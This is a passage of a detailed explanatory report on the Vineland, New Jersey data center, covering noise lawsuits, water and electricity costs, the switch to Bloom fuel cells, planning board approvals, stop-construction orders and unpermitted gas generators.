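DataOne's explanation could still be partly true. If the first generators supplied electricity to the construction crews, the company might have counted their hum as construction noise. That was less plausible by 2026, because Nebius had customers' computers running and DataOne described the generators as a stopgap. TechSpot reported that in November DataOne asked the state to let 58 of them run full-time until its fuel cells were ready. Measuring the sound with the generators on and off, or analyzing a recording, would be a better test, because engines and fans produce peaks at different frequencies. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Vineland.

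Whatever the source of the noise, the project has turned out much louder than the planning board was told to expect. According to the December complaint, a representative said at the June 2024 hearing that "data centers almost have no noise to them at all". The developer added on-site gas power to the plan later, in 2025.

### The noise lawsuits

Residents filed three lawsuits over the noise, and two were still active in early December 2026. Montgomery and Gentile filed the first against DataOne in federal court on May 26. They alleged negligence, private nuisance (an unreasonable interference with people's use of their homes) and public nuisance (harm to the wider community). They wanted to represent everyone living within a mile, about 1,013 households.

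That case ended in less than a month without a ruling on the noise. A federal court can usually hear a dispute under state law only if the two sides are citizens of different states, and on June 12 the judge found that the plaintiffs had not properly stated DataOne's citizenship. Crowell & Moring reported that the plaintiffs withdrew the case on June 19 and kept the right to file again.

The second lawsuit, brought by three plaintiffs in New Jersey Superior Court, is also against DataOne alone. It alleges that the company failed to soundproof its engines and cooling systems. In mid-November, Judge James Swift denied a motion to dismiss it, according to WHYY's *Fight over Vineland data center noise stays alive* (2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't establish that the allegations are true. Laura Sheets, an attorney for the residents, said that 1,000 residents within 1.5 miles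 could be eligible to join. She may have meant households, since the first lawsuit counted more residents than that within one mile.

Neighbors who are not part of the lawsuit also described the noise to WHYY. Tiffany Leone-Vespa, who lives about a mile from the data center, said the noise makes her house vibrate and that she pays a landscaper to mow her lawn so she can stay indoors. Ryan Suppi, who lives about 1.5 miles away, compared the noise to a loud lawn mower.

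Jason Hernandez, Amber Ayrer and Sharon Freeman filed the third lawsuit in federal court on December 2. It is the first to name Nebius and Microsoft as well as DataOne. All three plaintiffs live within a mile of the site. Hernandez soundproofed his five-year-old daughter's bedroom, but he says she still can't sleep. The plaintiffs say neighbors have made more than 100 noise complaints. They also allege that Microsoft helped to fund and plan the data center and has its own engineers there. Microsoft's role will probably be a central dispute, because the company is formally only the customer.

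The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages and a court order requiring the companies to stop the harm or shut down the data center. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms that brought the case, blames both the generators and the cooling systems. The lawyers think more than 10,000 people within about three miles could eventually join. Microsoft told WHYY that it expects its suppliers and partners to meet their legal obligations, while Nebius and DataOne declined to comment.

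## Spring and summer 2026: what the figures show about water and electricity

People in Vineland complained about the data center's noise, which they could record on their phones. Many also expected the data center to drain local water and raise their electric bills. Some data centers have done both, but the extent depends on their cooling systems and power sources.

### How the cooling system uses water

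The water in DataOne's closed loop carries heat from the chips to chillers, refrigeration machines that use the fans to pass the heat to the outside air. Because the pipes are sealed, the loop loses very little water once it is full. According to Pinelands Alliance, Beyney said at the January town hall that filling the loop takes millions of gallons from the city utility.

The system loses water mainly on hot days. Fans work less well as the outside air warms up, so DataOne plans to spray a mist that cools the air as it evaporates. The company then has to replace that water.

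A data center's water use depends largely on its cooling system, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). Newer and larger data centers often use evaporative cooling, which consumes far more water than a closed loop. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. If the Vineland data center removed 300 MW of heat this way around the clock, it would need about 2.8 million gallons a day, a third of what the city utility supplies. Air cooling avoids most of this water use, but the chillers and fans use more electricity and make more noise.

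Data centers also consume water indirectly, because many power plants need it to cool their steam. The Water Foundation cites an estimate that generating the electricity US data centers used in 2023 consumed 211 billion gallons, more than ten times what the centers consumed directly. The Vineland data center's fuel cells have no steam turbines, so its indirect water use should be lower than that of a similar center on the grid.

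### From 20 million gallons to 8 million

In January, Beyney said the data center would not consume water while cooling its equipment, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He planned to fill the system once, then condense any further water it needed from the exhaust of the site's gas engines. Burning enough natural gas to generate 300 MW would release more than half a million gallons of water a day as vapor. But the exhaust has to cool before the vapor turns to liquid, which is harder in hot weather. Beyney said the system would need stored water when the temperature exceeded 104°F, which rarely happens in southern New Jersey. Pinelands Alliance thought DataOne would probably need city water in a long heat wave.

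In March, Beyney told WHYY that the data center would use up to 20 million gallons of water a year. He said none of it would come from the aquifer because the site would use waste heat to pull moisture from the air. In May, DataOne withdrew its application for the gas engines, which probably ended the plan to condense their exhaust. In August, WHYY reported that the developers now expected to use about 8 million gallons a year on average, drawn from the city's supply. The amount DataOne expected to take from the city therefore rose from almost nothing to about 8 million gallons a year, even though its estimate of total use fell.

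Nebius gives a third figure on its website, about seven Olympic swimming pools a year. At 660,000 gallons per pool, that is 4.6 million gallons. Nebius doesn't explain why its figure is lower than DataOne's.

| Estimate | Gallons a year | Gallons a day | Compared with the city's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyney, March 2026 | Up to 20 million | 55,000 | 0.7% |
| DataOne, August 2026 | About 8 million | 22,000 | 0.3% |
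| Nebius, undated | About 4.6 million | 13,000 | 0.15% |

The last column uses the 3 billion gallons a year that Vineland's water utility supplies, and all three amounts are small. At 300 gallons a day per household, DataOne's two estimates equal the use of roughly 75 to 180 homes. The largest data centers can use up to 5 million gallons a day, according to WHYY, or about 90 to 230 times as much as DataOne estimates for Vineland. That figure does not apply to Vineland, which uses a different kind of cooling.

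DataOne's figure of eight million gallons is still a forecast. That much water would cover about three days of full evaporative cooling at 300 MW, so the estimate assumes that the mist will run rarely or provide only a small part of the cooling. Nobody appears to have published meter readings from the site. In October 2025, Governor Phil Murphy vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water and energy use every quarter, according to *What Does the New Data Center Approved in Vineland Mean*, an article in The Gleaner, the Rutgers-Camden student newspaper.

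### Hot days, wastewater and the aquifer

An annual average can understate the data center's water use on hot days, which matter most to a water utility. Vineland supplies about 8.2 million gallons on an average day. If the data center used its whole 8 million gallons on 30 hot days, it would need about 267,000 gallons a day, or 3 percent of the average daily supply. Residents also water their lawns and farmers irrigate on those days. Jenna Williams, who lives about four miles from the site, told WHYY that people are sometimes asked to ration water in very hot weather and to shower every other day.

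Most utilities can manage three percent, though less easily in a drought. Nebius says the site will store water, which would help if the tanks are large enough and DataOne fills them before a heat wave. The Water Foundation wants companies to report their peak demand as well as their annual totals, partly because residents can end up paying for new water infrastructure. The ten-year engineering study that Vineland's utility requested in 2024 would be the obvious place to address peak demand.

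DataOne has also said little about its wastewater. Casandia Bellevue, the Earthjustice attorney, asked whether the company would have to dispose of used water and whether that water would contain hazardous chemicals. Closed loops usually contain additives that prevent rust and bacteria, and operators sometimes have to drain them. Evaporation leaves minerals in the remaining water. The August plan includes a water treatment plant, but WHYY reported that Bellevue's questions were still unanswered after the six-hour hearing.

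Wastewater matters more in Vineland than in many places because of the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, a body of groundwater under much of southern New Jersey. It supplies about a million people, according to New Jersey 101.5, and feeds streams, wetlands and farm wells. The aquifer is shallow and sandy, so rain and chemical spills can soak into it easily. The data center is about 200 feet from wetlands near Manantico Creek and lies in a wellhead protection area, a zone around a public well where pollution could reach the drinking water.

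Michael Atkinson, the flower farmer, also worries about the amount of water. His wells are fairly shallow, and he wondered whether he would have to drill new ones. If DataOne buys 22,000 gallons a day from the city, it is unlikely to noticeably lower the water level in wells almost two miles away. A large new well on the site could have a greater effect. The DEP told New Jersey 101.5 in March that it had received no applications from the project for water use or allocation. That is reassuring about new wells but is little guide to total use, because a customer of a city utility doesn't need its own allocation permit.

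However, buying city water very probably still draws on the same aquifer, because Vineland's utility relies on wells. The Pinelands Alliance points out that the data center's heavy water use could affect the protected Pinelands even though the site is outside the boundary. On the current estimates, contamination is a more serious concern than depletion.

### How data centers raise bills through PJM

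Unlike its water use, a data center's electricity use can raise bills hundreds of miles away. PJM, which runs the grid and power market for 67 million people, has to make sure there are enough power plants for the hottest and coldest days. It does this with capacity auctions, normally held three years ahead. PJM forecasts the highest demand, adds a reserve and pays power plants to be available. Every plant in an area receives the same price, which depends on the most expensive offer PJM has to accept. Companies that sell electricity to homes pay for this capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

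When power plants are scarce, a small increase in demand can make all capacity much more expensive. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated how large new loads, most of them data centers, affected the auction for 2026/27. They raised the amount of capacity PJM bought by 0.7 percent and the total cost by 82.1 percent, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, the Board of Public Utilities.

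| Year of delivery, starting in June | Regional price per MW per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

The last three prices are at a temporary cap that PJM agreed on with state governors and federal regulators. New Jersey's price rose less steeply than the regional price in 2025/26, fivefold rather than ninefold, because the state was already paying more in 2024/25 ($53.60).

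PJM (2026) announced the latest results on July 14. The capacity it bought was worth $16.4 billion but fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target. PJM said the shortfall meant smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts.

A home that draws 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest needs about $30 of capacity a month at $325 per MW-day, up from about $5 at New Jersey's 2024/25 price. That $25 increase is close to what New Jersey customers experienced. Lahvis and colleagues report that average bills in the state were roughly 17 to 20 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024. The price rose much less in the following auction, to $329.17, and PJM (2025) expected this to add 1.5 to 5 percent to some customers' bills.

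### The data center share of the increase

Data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the latest auction's cost, the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, said in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). He put their share of the last four auctions' cost at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent. These figures leave out the higher energy and transmission costs that he also attributes to data centers. The figures would have been higher without the price cap, and the monitor estimated that the December 2025 auction alone would have cost $9.9 billion more, Utility Dive reported.

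Data centers were probably the largest cause of the jump in capacity prices in the 2025/26 auction, but other costs also affect what people pay. The monitor's comparison for that auction implies that large new loads accounted for about 64 percent of the capacity cost. Capacity made up only 15.8 percent of the wholesale cost of power in 2025, up from 6.5 percent in 2024. New Jersey Policy Perspective, an advocacy group, says that data centers caused nearly 70 percent of the increase in demand in the auction and so drove the 20 percent rise in bills. This is roughly right but too simple, because the share of new demand doesn't show how much data centers added to bills.

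SemiAnalysis, which sells research on AI and energy, puts more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that PJM's auction design and errors in its grid model were the main reasons bills rose, and they estimate that the errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The two explanations are compatible because data centers add demand and PJM's rules determine how much everyone else pays for it. Lahvis and colleagues also blame long waits for grid connections, slow permits and a shortage of gas turbines, which keep new power plants from coming online in response to high prices.

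Customers can also pay for data centers that nobody builds, since PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. In summer 2025, large loads in the Dominion zone, which is centered on Virginia, used 12 percent more power than PJM had forecast, but in three other zones the forecast additions didn't appear at all. *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter to PJM from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, cited the "worsening climate for local approvals" as one reason for uncertainty. Town bans could therefore affect how much capacity PJM needs to buy, if PJM takes them into account.

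PJM scheduled its next auction for December 2026. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They said going ahead could unnecessarily cost consumers billions of dollars.

### Whether Vineland adds to electric bills

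At 300 MW, the data center would use nearly twice as much power as the rest of Vineland does now, The Gleaner reported. Drawing all of that from the grid would add to the shortage, but DataOne plans to generate most of its own electricity, which is close to what the market monitor recommends. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own generation, and to buy capacity in a separate auction if they can't. Lahvis and colleagues likewise want data centers to pay the costs they create, an approach New Jersey adopted in a 2026 law.

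Nebius says the project will have "zero impact on area ratepayers" and describes its power as "off-grid". In March, however, WHYY reported that 15 percent of the electricity would come from two utilities, Vineland's own and Atlantic City Electric. New Jersey 101.5, citing the Asbury Park Press, reported that Atlantic City Electric would supply about 5 MW. Fifteen percent of the 350 MW then planned is about 52 MW, roughly ten times the 5 MW reported for Atlantic City Electric.

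These figures probably describe different stages of the project. The 5 MW matches what the developer first expected from the city's substation, while the 15 percent was for the finished data center. The August 2026 plan also supports the larger figure, because the fuel cell supplier guarantees about 250 MW and a site that uses 300 MW would need around 50 MW from elsewhere. Either way, a data center that regularly draws power from the utilities is not off-grid.

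Fifty megawatts would have very little effect on the regional price. PJM expected peak demand of about 156,000 MW in 2026, and 50 MW is 0.03 percent of that. While the price is at the cap, extra demand can't raise it and only adds to the shortage, which 50 MW would increase by less than 1 percent. The problem is the number of data centers adding similar demand. PJM attributes about 30,000 MW of the growth in peak demand from 2024 to 2030 to data centers, as much as 100 sites the size of Vineland.

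Local costs are harder to rule out. If the fuel cells broke down and DataOne expected the grid to replace them, the utilities would need equipment and capacity for far more than 50 MW. The planned gas tank would help if the pipeline failed, but it couldn't replace broken fuel cells. A utility might also include the whole 300 MW in its forecast to PJM, and customers could then pay for capacity that the data center never used. DataOne could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its agreements with the two utilities.

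Making power on the site also shifts some demand from electricity to natural gas. The fuel cells would release more than 2 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year, which implies they would use about as much gas as 200,000 homes. Gas plants provide 46 percent of PJM's capacity, so higher gas prices would raise electric bills too. One data center is unlikely to change gas prices much, but Lahvis and colleagues expect demand across the region to keep growing for decades. If the fuel cells work as promised, DataOne's plan would have little direct effect on electric bills, but it would not have "zero impact."

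### Claims of $600 bills and failing taps

By April 2026, people were linking the Vineland data center to much larger increases. *Cumberland County Pulse*, an automated news digest, repeated the claim in two very different forms. In one answer it referred to utility bills "exceeding $600", and in the next it said that bills had "increased by $600 or more". A large house with electric heating could have a $600 bill in a cold month, and after a 20 percent increase, about $100 of that would be new. An increase of $600 would be more than three times the average monthly bill in New Jersey.

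That average, about $164, comes from an analysis by the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) at Rutgers University. Bills were about $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data center, but the difference was statistically borderline and weakened under a stricter comparison. The study can't show that data centers have no effect on bills, because utilities generally spread their costs over a whole service territory, so customers in neighboring ZIP codes would pay too. But it does make an extra $600 for people living near a data center very hard to believe.

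The timing also suggests that the Vineland data center did not cause the 2025 jump in electricity rates. PJM held the auction that led to the jump in the summer of 2024, the year before DataOne broke ground in Vineland. New Jersey customers had been paying the higher rates for months by the time Nebius reported its first delivery there. Floodlight found that the data center was still running on its own gas generators in the summer of 2026. Data centers across the region were a large part of the reason people's bills rose, but there is no good evidence that this one added hundreds of dollars to anyone's bill.

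Claims that the data center has made taps run dry have even less support. Nobody appears to have documented a dry tap or well in Vineland that resulted from the data center. The rationing that Jenna Williams described in March must have happened in earlier summers, before the first building was in use. Atkinson was asking what might happen to his wells and did not say they had failed. Data centers elsewhere have drained residents' wells, according to WHYY, and people in Vineland understandably fear the same.

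## May to August 2026: the switch to fuel cells and the second approval

DataOne first planned to power the Vineland data center with large natural gas piston engines, a type commonly used in cruise ships. The manufacturer, Bergen Engines, had an order for 36, which the Sierra Club put at a total of 403 MW. DataOne's plan for the site included 32 engines, five of them for backup, and six emergency diesel generators. The City of Vineland Planning Board's notice for the March hearing lists a 165,805-square-foot power building to hold the engines and a tank for liquefied natural gas (LNG).

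In WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount over noise*, Beyney said that the plan's pollution controls would cut emissions by 95 percent and that the system would also capture carbon dioxide. "We're not polluting more than 200 cows," he said. For greenhouse gases, that comparison is far too low. A year's methane from 200 cows warms the climate about as much as several hundred tons of carbon dioxide, while 27 engines running all year would release about a million tons. Even if DataOne had captured 95 percent of that, around 50,000 tons would have remained.

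### Why DataOne dropped the engines

The engines needed an air permit, but the application stalled at the DEP. Floodlight reviewed public records and reported that the agency had found multiple deficiencies in the application. According to Cleanview, the DEP's notices focused on a neighboring Corning glass factory that already has a permit as a significant source of air pollution.

Regulators can treat neighboring plants as a single source of pollution if they are under "common control". This stops companies from avoiding strict rules by dividing a large polluter into several small ones. If the DEP had grouped the data center with the factory, DataOne would have had to go through Title V, the slower federal process. Cleanview does not explain what connected the two businesses.

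On March 30, four days after the planning board was supposed to hear the engine plan, a DataOne representative emailed the DEP that the project was "evaluating an alternative power technology". DataOne withdrew the permit application in May. The City of Vineland Planning Board's *Planning Board Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May 28 still listed the engine building, although Nebius had announced the switch to fuel cells eight days earlier. The board postponed that hearing too.

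DataOne's attorney, Michael Fralinger, later told the board that the company had dropped the engines because of public outcry over their emissions. The outcry may have contributed, but the permit was probably more urgent. Nebius had promised to deliver all of Microsoft's computing capacity by the end of 2026, and a long Title V review would have threatened that schedule. In its announcement, Nebius said it had chosen fuel cells partly for their "fast time to power" and that they typically face "a lighter permitting burden" than equipment that burns fuel.

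### The agreement with Bloom Energy

The new supplier is Bloom Energy, a California company that makes solid oxide fuel cells. Nebius announced a first project of 328 MW that would start operating in 2026. The press release doesn't name Vineland, and it says the fuel cells would replace "gas turbines", whereas DataOne had ordered piston engines. But the capacity and timing match, and Cleanview identifies the project as Vineland.

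Nebius will pay up to $2.6 billion in service fees over ten years, according to Particle.news' *Nebius Signs 10‑Year, Up‑to‑$2.6 Billion Deal*. Reports often give this figure as the price, but Nebius is not buying the fuel cells. Bloom will continue to own them, and will install, run and maintain them.

If the full amount is for Vineland, it comes to $260 million a year. Bloom guarantees about 250 MW, which would produce 2.19 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year if it ran constantly. The fees would be about $119 per MWh before Nebius or DataOne paid for any gas, which is more than wholesale electricity usually costs in the region. But $260 million is about 7.5 percent of the average annual value of Microsoft's contract, and Microsoft can cancel computing capacity that arrives too late. Nebius may therefore benefit from paying more to get power soon.

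The 78 MW difference between the 328 MW installed and the 250 MW guaranteed is a reserve. Fuel cells lose output as they age, and technicians have to take some out of service for repairs.

Bloom's largest existing installation is an 80 MW project in South Korea, according to WHYY, and Vineland would be about four times that size. Scaling up would be easier than for a conventional power plant, because Bloom would install about a thousand small units of a kind it already makes. Running them together would be harder, because the computers' demand can change within seconds and the site would have only a limited grid connection as backup.

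The fuel cells would also cover an area three times the size of the engine building. The City of Vineland Planning Board's *Legal Notice* (2026) for the August 17 hearing lists nine areas for them, five of which have two or three levels. Together they would cover about 498,000 square feet of ground, or more than 11 acres.

### How the fuel cells make electricity

A solid oxide fuel cell is a thin ceramic plate with a coating on each side. It works at roughly 1,500°F and makes electricity in five steps:

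1. Filters remove sulfur from the natural gas, because sulfur would damage the cell.
2. The gas, which is mostly methane, reacts with steam on a hot catalyst and turns into hydrogen and carbon monoxide.
3. Hot air flows over the other side of the plate. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons there and becomes electrically charged.
4. The charged oxygen passes through the ceramic, which blocks electrons. On the fuel side it combines with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide to make water and carbon dioxide, and releases its electrons.
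5. The electrons can only return to the air side through an outside circuit. Their flow through that circuit is the electric current.

One cell produces less than a volt, so manufacturers stack many of them together.

When gas burns, the very hot flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A fuel cell is too cool for much of this to happen, and most of the nitrogen passes through on the air side without touching the fuel. Sulfur pollution is low because the filters catch the sulfur first, though the operator has to dispose of the used filters safely.

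This difference matters for the permit because New Jersey generally treats a site as a major source if it could emit 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. To stay below that threshold, a 300 MW plant running all year would have to emit less than about 0.02 pounds per MWh, which is very hard for gas engines even with good controls. DataOne might therefore have faced a Title V review even without the Corning factory. Bloom has published a rate of about 0.002 pounds per MWh, or between two and three tons a year for a plant of this size.

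Nearly all the carbon in methane, however, leaves as carbon dioxide whether the gas burns or reacts in a fuel cell. Without capturing the carbon dioxide, the only way to release less is to get more electricity from the same amount of gas.

### Checking the carbon dioxide figure

Marisa Blackshire, a Bloom vice president, confirmed under cross-examination on August 5 that the Vineland fuel cells would emit about 2.19 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year. That is nearly a million metric tons, or about as much as 215,000 cars emit. News reports usually round the figure to "more than 2 billion pounds".

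The estimate of 2 billion pounds a year is plausible. A plant that produces 300 MW all year generates 2.63 million MWh, so 2 billion pounds works out to about 760 pounds per MWh, and the exact figure from the hearing works out to 833. Bloom's data sheets have listed a range of 679 to 833 pounds per MWh, so the estimate is probably based on 300 MW of constant output and the least efficient performance in that range. At the same rate, fuel cells producing only the guaranteed 250 MW would emit about 1.8 billion pounds a year.

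| Source of electricity | Pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh |
|---|---|
| Vineland fuel cells, from the August testimony | 833 |
| Bloom's published range | 679 to 833 |
| New combined-cycle gas plant | About 750 to 800 |
| Average for the PJM grid in recent years | About 700 to 800 |
| Efficient gas engine | About 900 |
| Coal plant | More than 2,000 |

The last four rows are approximate. A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the waste heat to drive a second turbine, which makes it the most efficient common type of gas plant.

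Fralinger told the board that fuel cells release less carbon than traditional power generation. They release less than coal plants and the engines DataOne had planned to use, although the improvement over the engines is less than 10 percent. A new combined-cycle plant would release less than the fuel cells. The average for the PJM grid is also slightly lower, because nuclear plants supply much of its electricity without emitting carbon dioxide.

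But the comparison with the average is a little unfair to DataOne. If the data center took 300 MW from the grid, most of the extra electricity would come from gas and coal plants, because the nuclear plants already run almost constantly and could not produce more. Together, the gas and coal plants could easily emit more than 833 pounds per MWh. The grid also loses some electricity in its power lines. For the next few years, the fuel cells would probably do no more damage to the climate than grid power and might do less. That could change over a ten-year contract if PJM adds a lot of cleaner generation.

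Nebius calls the fuel cells "clean" and, in its press release, "virtually non-polluting". These descriptions are reasonable for smog and soot but misleading for carbon dioxide. The August estimate also suggests that DataOne no longer plans to capture much of the carbon, although Beyney had promised to do so with the engines.

### The LNG tank

DataOne wants to keep 1.5 million gallons of liquefied natural gas (LNG) in a tank on the site in case something interrupts the gas pipeline. The tank would stand about 60 feet tall, according to the Sierra Club. It was already part of the engine plan, and its area on the site plan did not change when DataOne switched to fuel cells.

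A full tank would run the data center for about two and a half days:

- A gallon of LNG contains about 83,000 British thermal units (Btu) of energy, so 1.5 million gallons contain about 125 billion Btu.
- At the emission rate from the hearing, the fuel cells would need about 7.1 million Btu of gas for each MWh. At 300 MW, they would use 2.1 billion Btu an hour.
- Dividing 125 billion by 2.1 billion gives about 59 hours.

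At 250 MW, the gas would last about 70 hours. Both times would be slightly shorter in practice, because operators normally leave some liquid in the tank to keep it cold. The supply would cover a short repair or a severe cold spell, but not a long pipeline failure unless trucks could keep refilling the tank.

The plan includes a filling station. If trucks bring the LNG, the first fill would take about 150 loads of 10,000 gallons each. Spills are a particular risk when workers connect hoses and transfer the liquid.

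Eric Reaman, the head of Cashman Preload Cryogenics, which makes the tank, testified that LNG cannot ignite inside it without an ignition source and that there is no oxygen inside to feed a fire. He said the tank has fire-resistant concrete, leak and heat detectors, and an automatic shutoff. His point about oxygen is correct but applies only inside the tank, and the main danger is a leak. LNG is stored at about −260°F, and when it spills it boils into roughly 600 times its volume of gas. The cold gas can drift along the ground and catch fire if it reaches a spark where it makes up about 5 to 15 percent of the air. A pool of spilled LNG can also burn with intense heat.

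Sustain South Jersey said in February that decision makers had ignored a warning from the city's Environmental Commission about hazardous materials on the site. Houses stand a few hundred feet from the property, so residents had good reason to ask how far a fire or gas cloud could reach.

The main American safety standard for LNG plants is NFPA 59A, from the National Fire Protection Association. It requires a barrier that can hold a spill, and enough space around the tank to keep dangerous heat and flammable gas away from neighbors. Federal pipeline rules make much of it mandatory, but they exempt LNG facilities used by the final consumer of the gas. DataOne may qualify for that exemption, in which case state and local fire and construction codes would matter more. The company does not appear to have published a map of the danger zones around the tank.

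### The August 5 hearing

The planning board heard the new plan on August 5. It moved the meeting from City Hall to the Landis Theater because it expected a large crowd. Witnesses for DataOne testified and answered questions for six hours, and the board ended the hearing at midnight without taking public comment. Many people had left by then. Zac Landicini of Sustain South Jersey said people felt that a speaker had dwelt on unimportant details to "run out the clock".

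DataOne's main argument was that the project would pay for its own power. Fralinger said that electric and gas customers would not subsidize it and that it would bear all its own financial risk. The New Jersey Business & Industry Association said the state should back AI projects that supply their own electricity (McKillop, 2026, *New Jersey Data Centers at a Crossroads*). The association also argued that the Vineland project fit Governor Mikie Sherrill's position that such projects should generate their own power or pay for what they take from the grid. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican congressman from the area, had told New Jersey 101.5 earlier in the year that he was reassured about energy because DataOne planned to generate its own.

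Blackshire told the board that the technology is quieter than a hair dryer. The comparison is not very informative for a site with about a thousand units, which together would be about 30 decibels louder than one. If each unit measured 70 decibels from six feet away, all of them would produce about 47 decibels at a house half a mile away with nothing blocking the sound. That would be just under the nighttime limit of 50, not counting the noise from more than 400 cooling fans.

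She also said the fuel cells' emissions are so low that New Jersey does not require an air permit for them. Casandia Bellevue of Earthjustice disagreed. WHYY reported after the vote that it was still unclear which further approvals DataOne needed. The DEP told Floodlight that month that it was not reviewing any permit applications for power generators at the site. Whether the state requires a permit matters to DataOne because avoiding a long permit review was one of the main advantages of fuel cells.

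Landicini also worried about wastewater from the cooling system and about flooding, because the site would use planted basins to absorb runoff from a very large paved area. Heavy rain had fallen the day before the hearing, during a drought, when dry soil absorbs water poorly.

### The stop-construction orders

DataOne brought in fuel cells before the board made its decision. Hunterbrook Media, a news outlet affiliated with an investment fund, first reported the work on X, and Sustain South Jersey asked the city to stop it. In August, before the board voted, the city issued two stop-construction orders. In the orders, the city alleged that DataOne had started work on the fuel cells and the LNG tank without approval, according to documents WHYY obtained. According to one passage, the city had "no prior approvals, plans or permits in reference to Bloom Energy Units".

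DataOne replied that the orders covered only "equipment placement work under the approved site plan" and would not delay the project. The company has a point that placing equipment is different from building a power plant, and it is unclear how much work crews had done. But the board had last approved a plan in June 2025, and the Vineland Planning Board minutes for that meeting describe three gas-fired power buildings and some small generators, with no mention of fuel cells or an LNG tank. Site plan approval also does not replace the construction permit that the city said was missing.

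Ben Raabe, who heads a contracting company, told WHYY that builders of large projects regularly begin some work before they have every permit. A city may approve clearing and grading, for example, while still reviewing the structure. Problems arise when crews move on to work that their permits don't cover. Raabe said data centers are especially prone to this because tenants sign leases that depend on a fixed opening date.

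If DataOne ignored the orders, it could face a penalty of $2,000 per violation per day. Landicini said companies with this much money "can eat the fines". By comparison, Microsoft's contract with Nebius is worth about $9.5 million a day on average over five years. The power to halt work was therefore a greater threat than the penalty, but DataOne could resume once it had the required approvals and permits, and it could appeal the orders to a county construction board.

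### The vote on August 17

The board met again at the Landis Theater on August 17, and a couple hundred people came. Dozens asked the board to reject the plan, and nobody from the public spoke in favor of it. Eric Rodriguez, a resident, told the board, "This isn't something that needs to be rushed," and said people were still waiting for many answers.

Shortly before midnight, the board approved the plan by 8 to 1, and the audience booed. John Casadia voted against it because he thought DataOne had not been transparent enough and wanted a "thorough investigation" of the environmental effects first. He had voted for the June 2025 plan, which also included a large gas power plant. The other members based their votes on the zoning.

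Nichole Gardner, the co-chair of Sustain South Jersey, called the decision irresponsible and accused the board of ignoring "flawed designs" and risks to public safety. The two sides disagreed partly because residents were asking whether the project was safe and good for Vineland, while the board's majority was asking whether it complied with the zoning. But a planning board can ask for more information about things it does review, such as drainage and site layout, and Casadia's request for an investigation was not unreasonable given how much DataOne had changed the plan.

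The vote also came late in construction. In its notice, the board described the data center's two-story expansion as already under construction, and the fuel cells had started to arrive. Rejecting the plan would have left DataOne with a partly finished data center and no approved way to power all of it.

Opponents can challenge a planning board's approval in New Jersey Superior Court, usually within 45 days after notice of the decision is published. The press does not appear to have reported such a challenge by early December, although it could have missed one. A challenge would have been difficult to win, because judges generally uphold a board's decision unless it was arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable. Opponents might have had a better chance by arguing that a 328 MW power plant is a separate use that the zoning does not allow.

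After the vote, DataOne said it expected the data center to operate at full capacity by the end of the year. *Nebius Group (NASDAQ: NBIS) Powers Up First Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Block* (Scott, 2026) reported on October 25 that the first block of fuel cells was running. The article appeared in the Foreign Policy Journal, a small outlet. A single block would supply only part of the planned 328 MW. In November, DataOne still wanted to keep its gas generators running.

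## August to December 2026: the unpermitted generators and the state fine

Sixty-two gas generators, each about the size of a tractor-trailer, were already running on the site without an air permit when the Vineland planning board approved the fuel cells on August 17. Together they could produce nearly 123 MW, or about 2 MW each, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026). The DEP had seen them during an inspection on July 29. The public learned about them on August 27, when Floodlight and the Guardian published a joint investigation.

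### Counting generators by their heat

The week before, Floodlight had flown a drone with a thermal camera alongside the site and counted at least 45 of the 62 generators running. Unlike an ordinary photograph, a thermal image shows whether a generator is on. The camera records infrared radiation, which increases steeply with temperature. The exhaust of a working gas engine is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, so a running generator looks bright next to one that is off.

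A single count could mislead, because an engine stays hot after it stops and one flight covers only a short period. Floodlight also had thermal footage that a data intelligence company had recorded in late June, which appears to show 25 of the generators running. Maintenance logs suggested that the first generators had started in October 2025.

DataOne confirmed much of this in a letter to the DEP, apparently written on August 28, the day after the investigation came out. *NJ data center emitted staggering amounts of air pollution* (Simon, 2026) describes the letter, which Simon obtained through a public records request. The table combines DataOne's dates with the aerial counts and the DEP's inspection.

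| Date | Generators | Most power they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First 16 start operating | 32 MW |
| Early February 2026 | Another 16 start, for a total of 32 | 63 MW |
| Late June 2026 | About 25 running at once | 50 MW |
| July 29, 2026 | DEP inspectors see all 62 | 123 MW |
| August 2026 | At least 45 running at once | 89 MW |

The first 16 generators started the month before Nebius reported its first delivery to Microsoft, and the next 16 started in the month of the second delivery. The generators were therefore probably there to power the computers and not just the construction work. By August, the running generators could have supplied all of the roughly 70 MW that the first phase needs.

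According to the letter, the generators had run for a combined 46,000-plus hours by the time the inspectors noticed them. That is an average of six or seven running at any moment from October to late July. The counts of 25 in June and 45 in August suggest that DataOne was using them much more heavily by the summer.

### What the DEP missed in December

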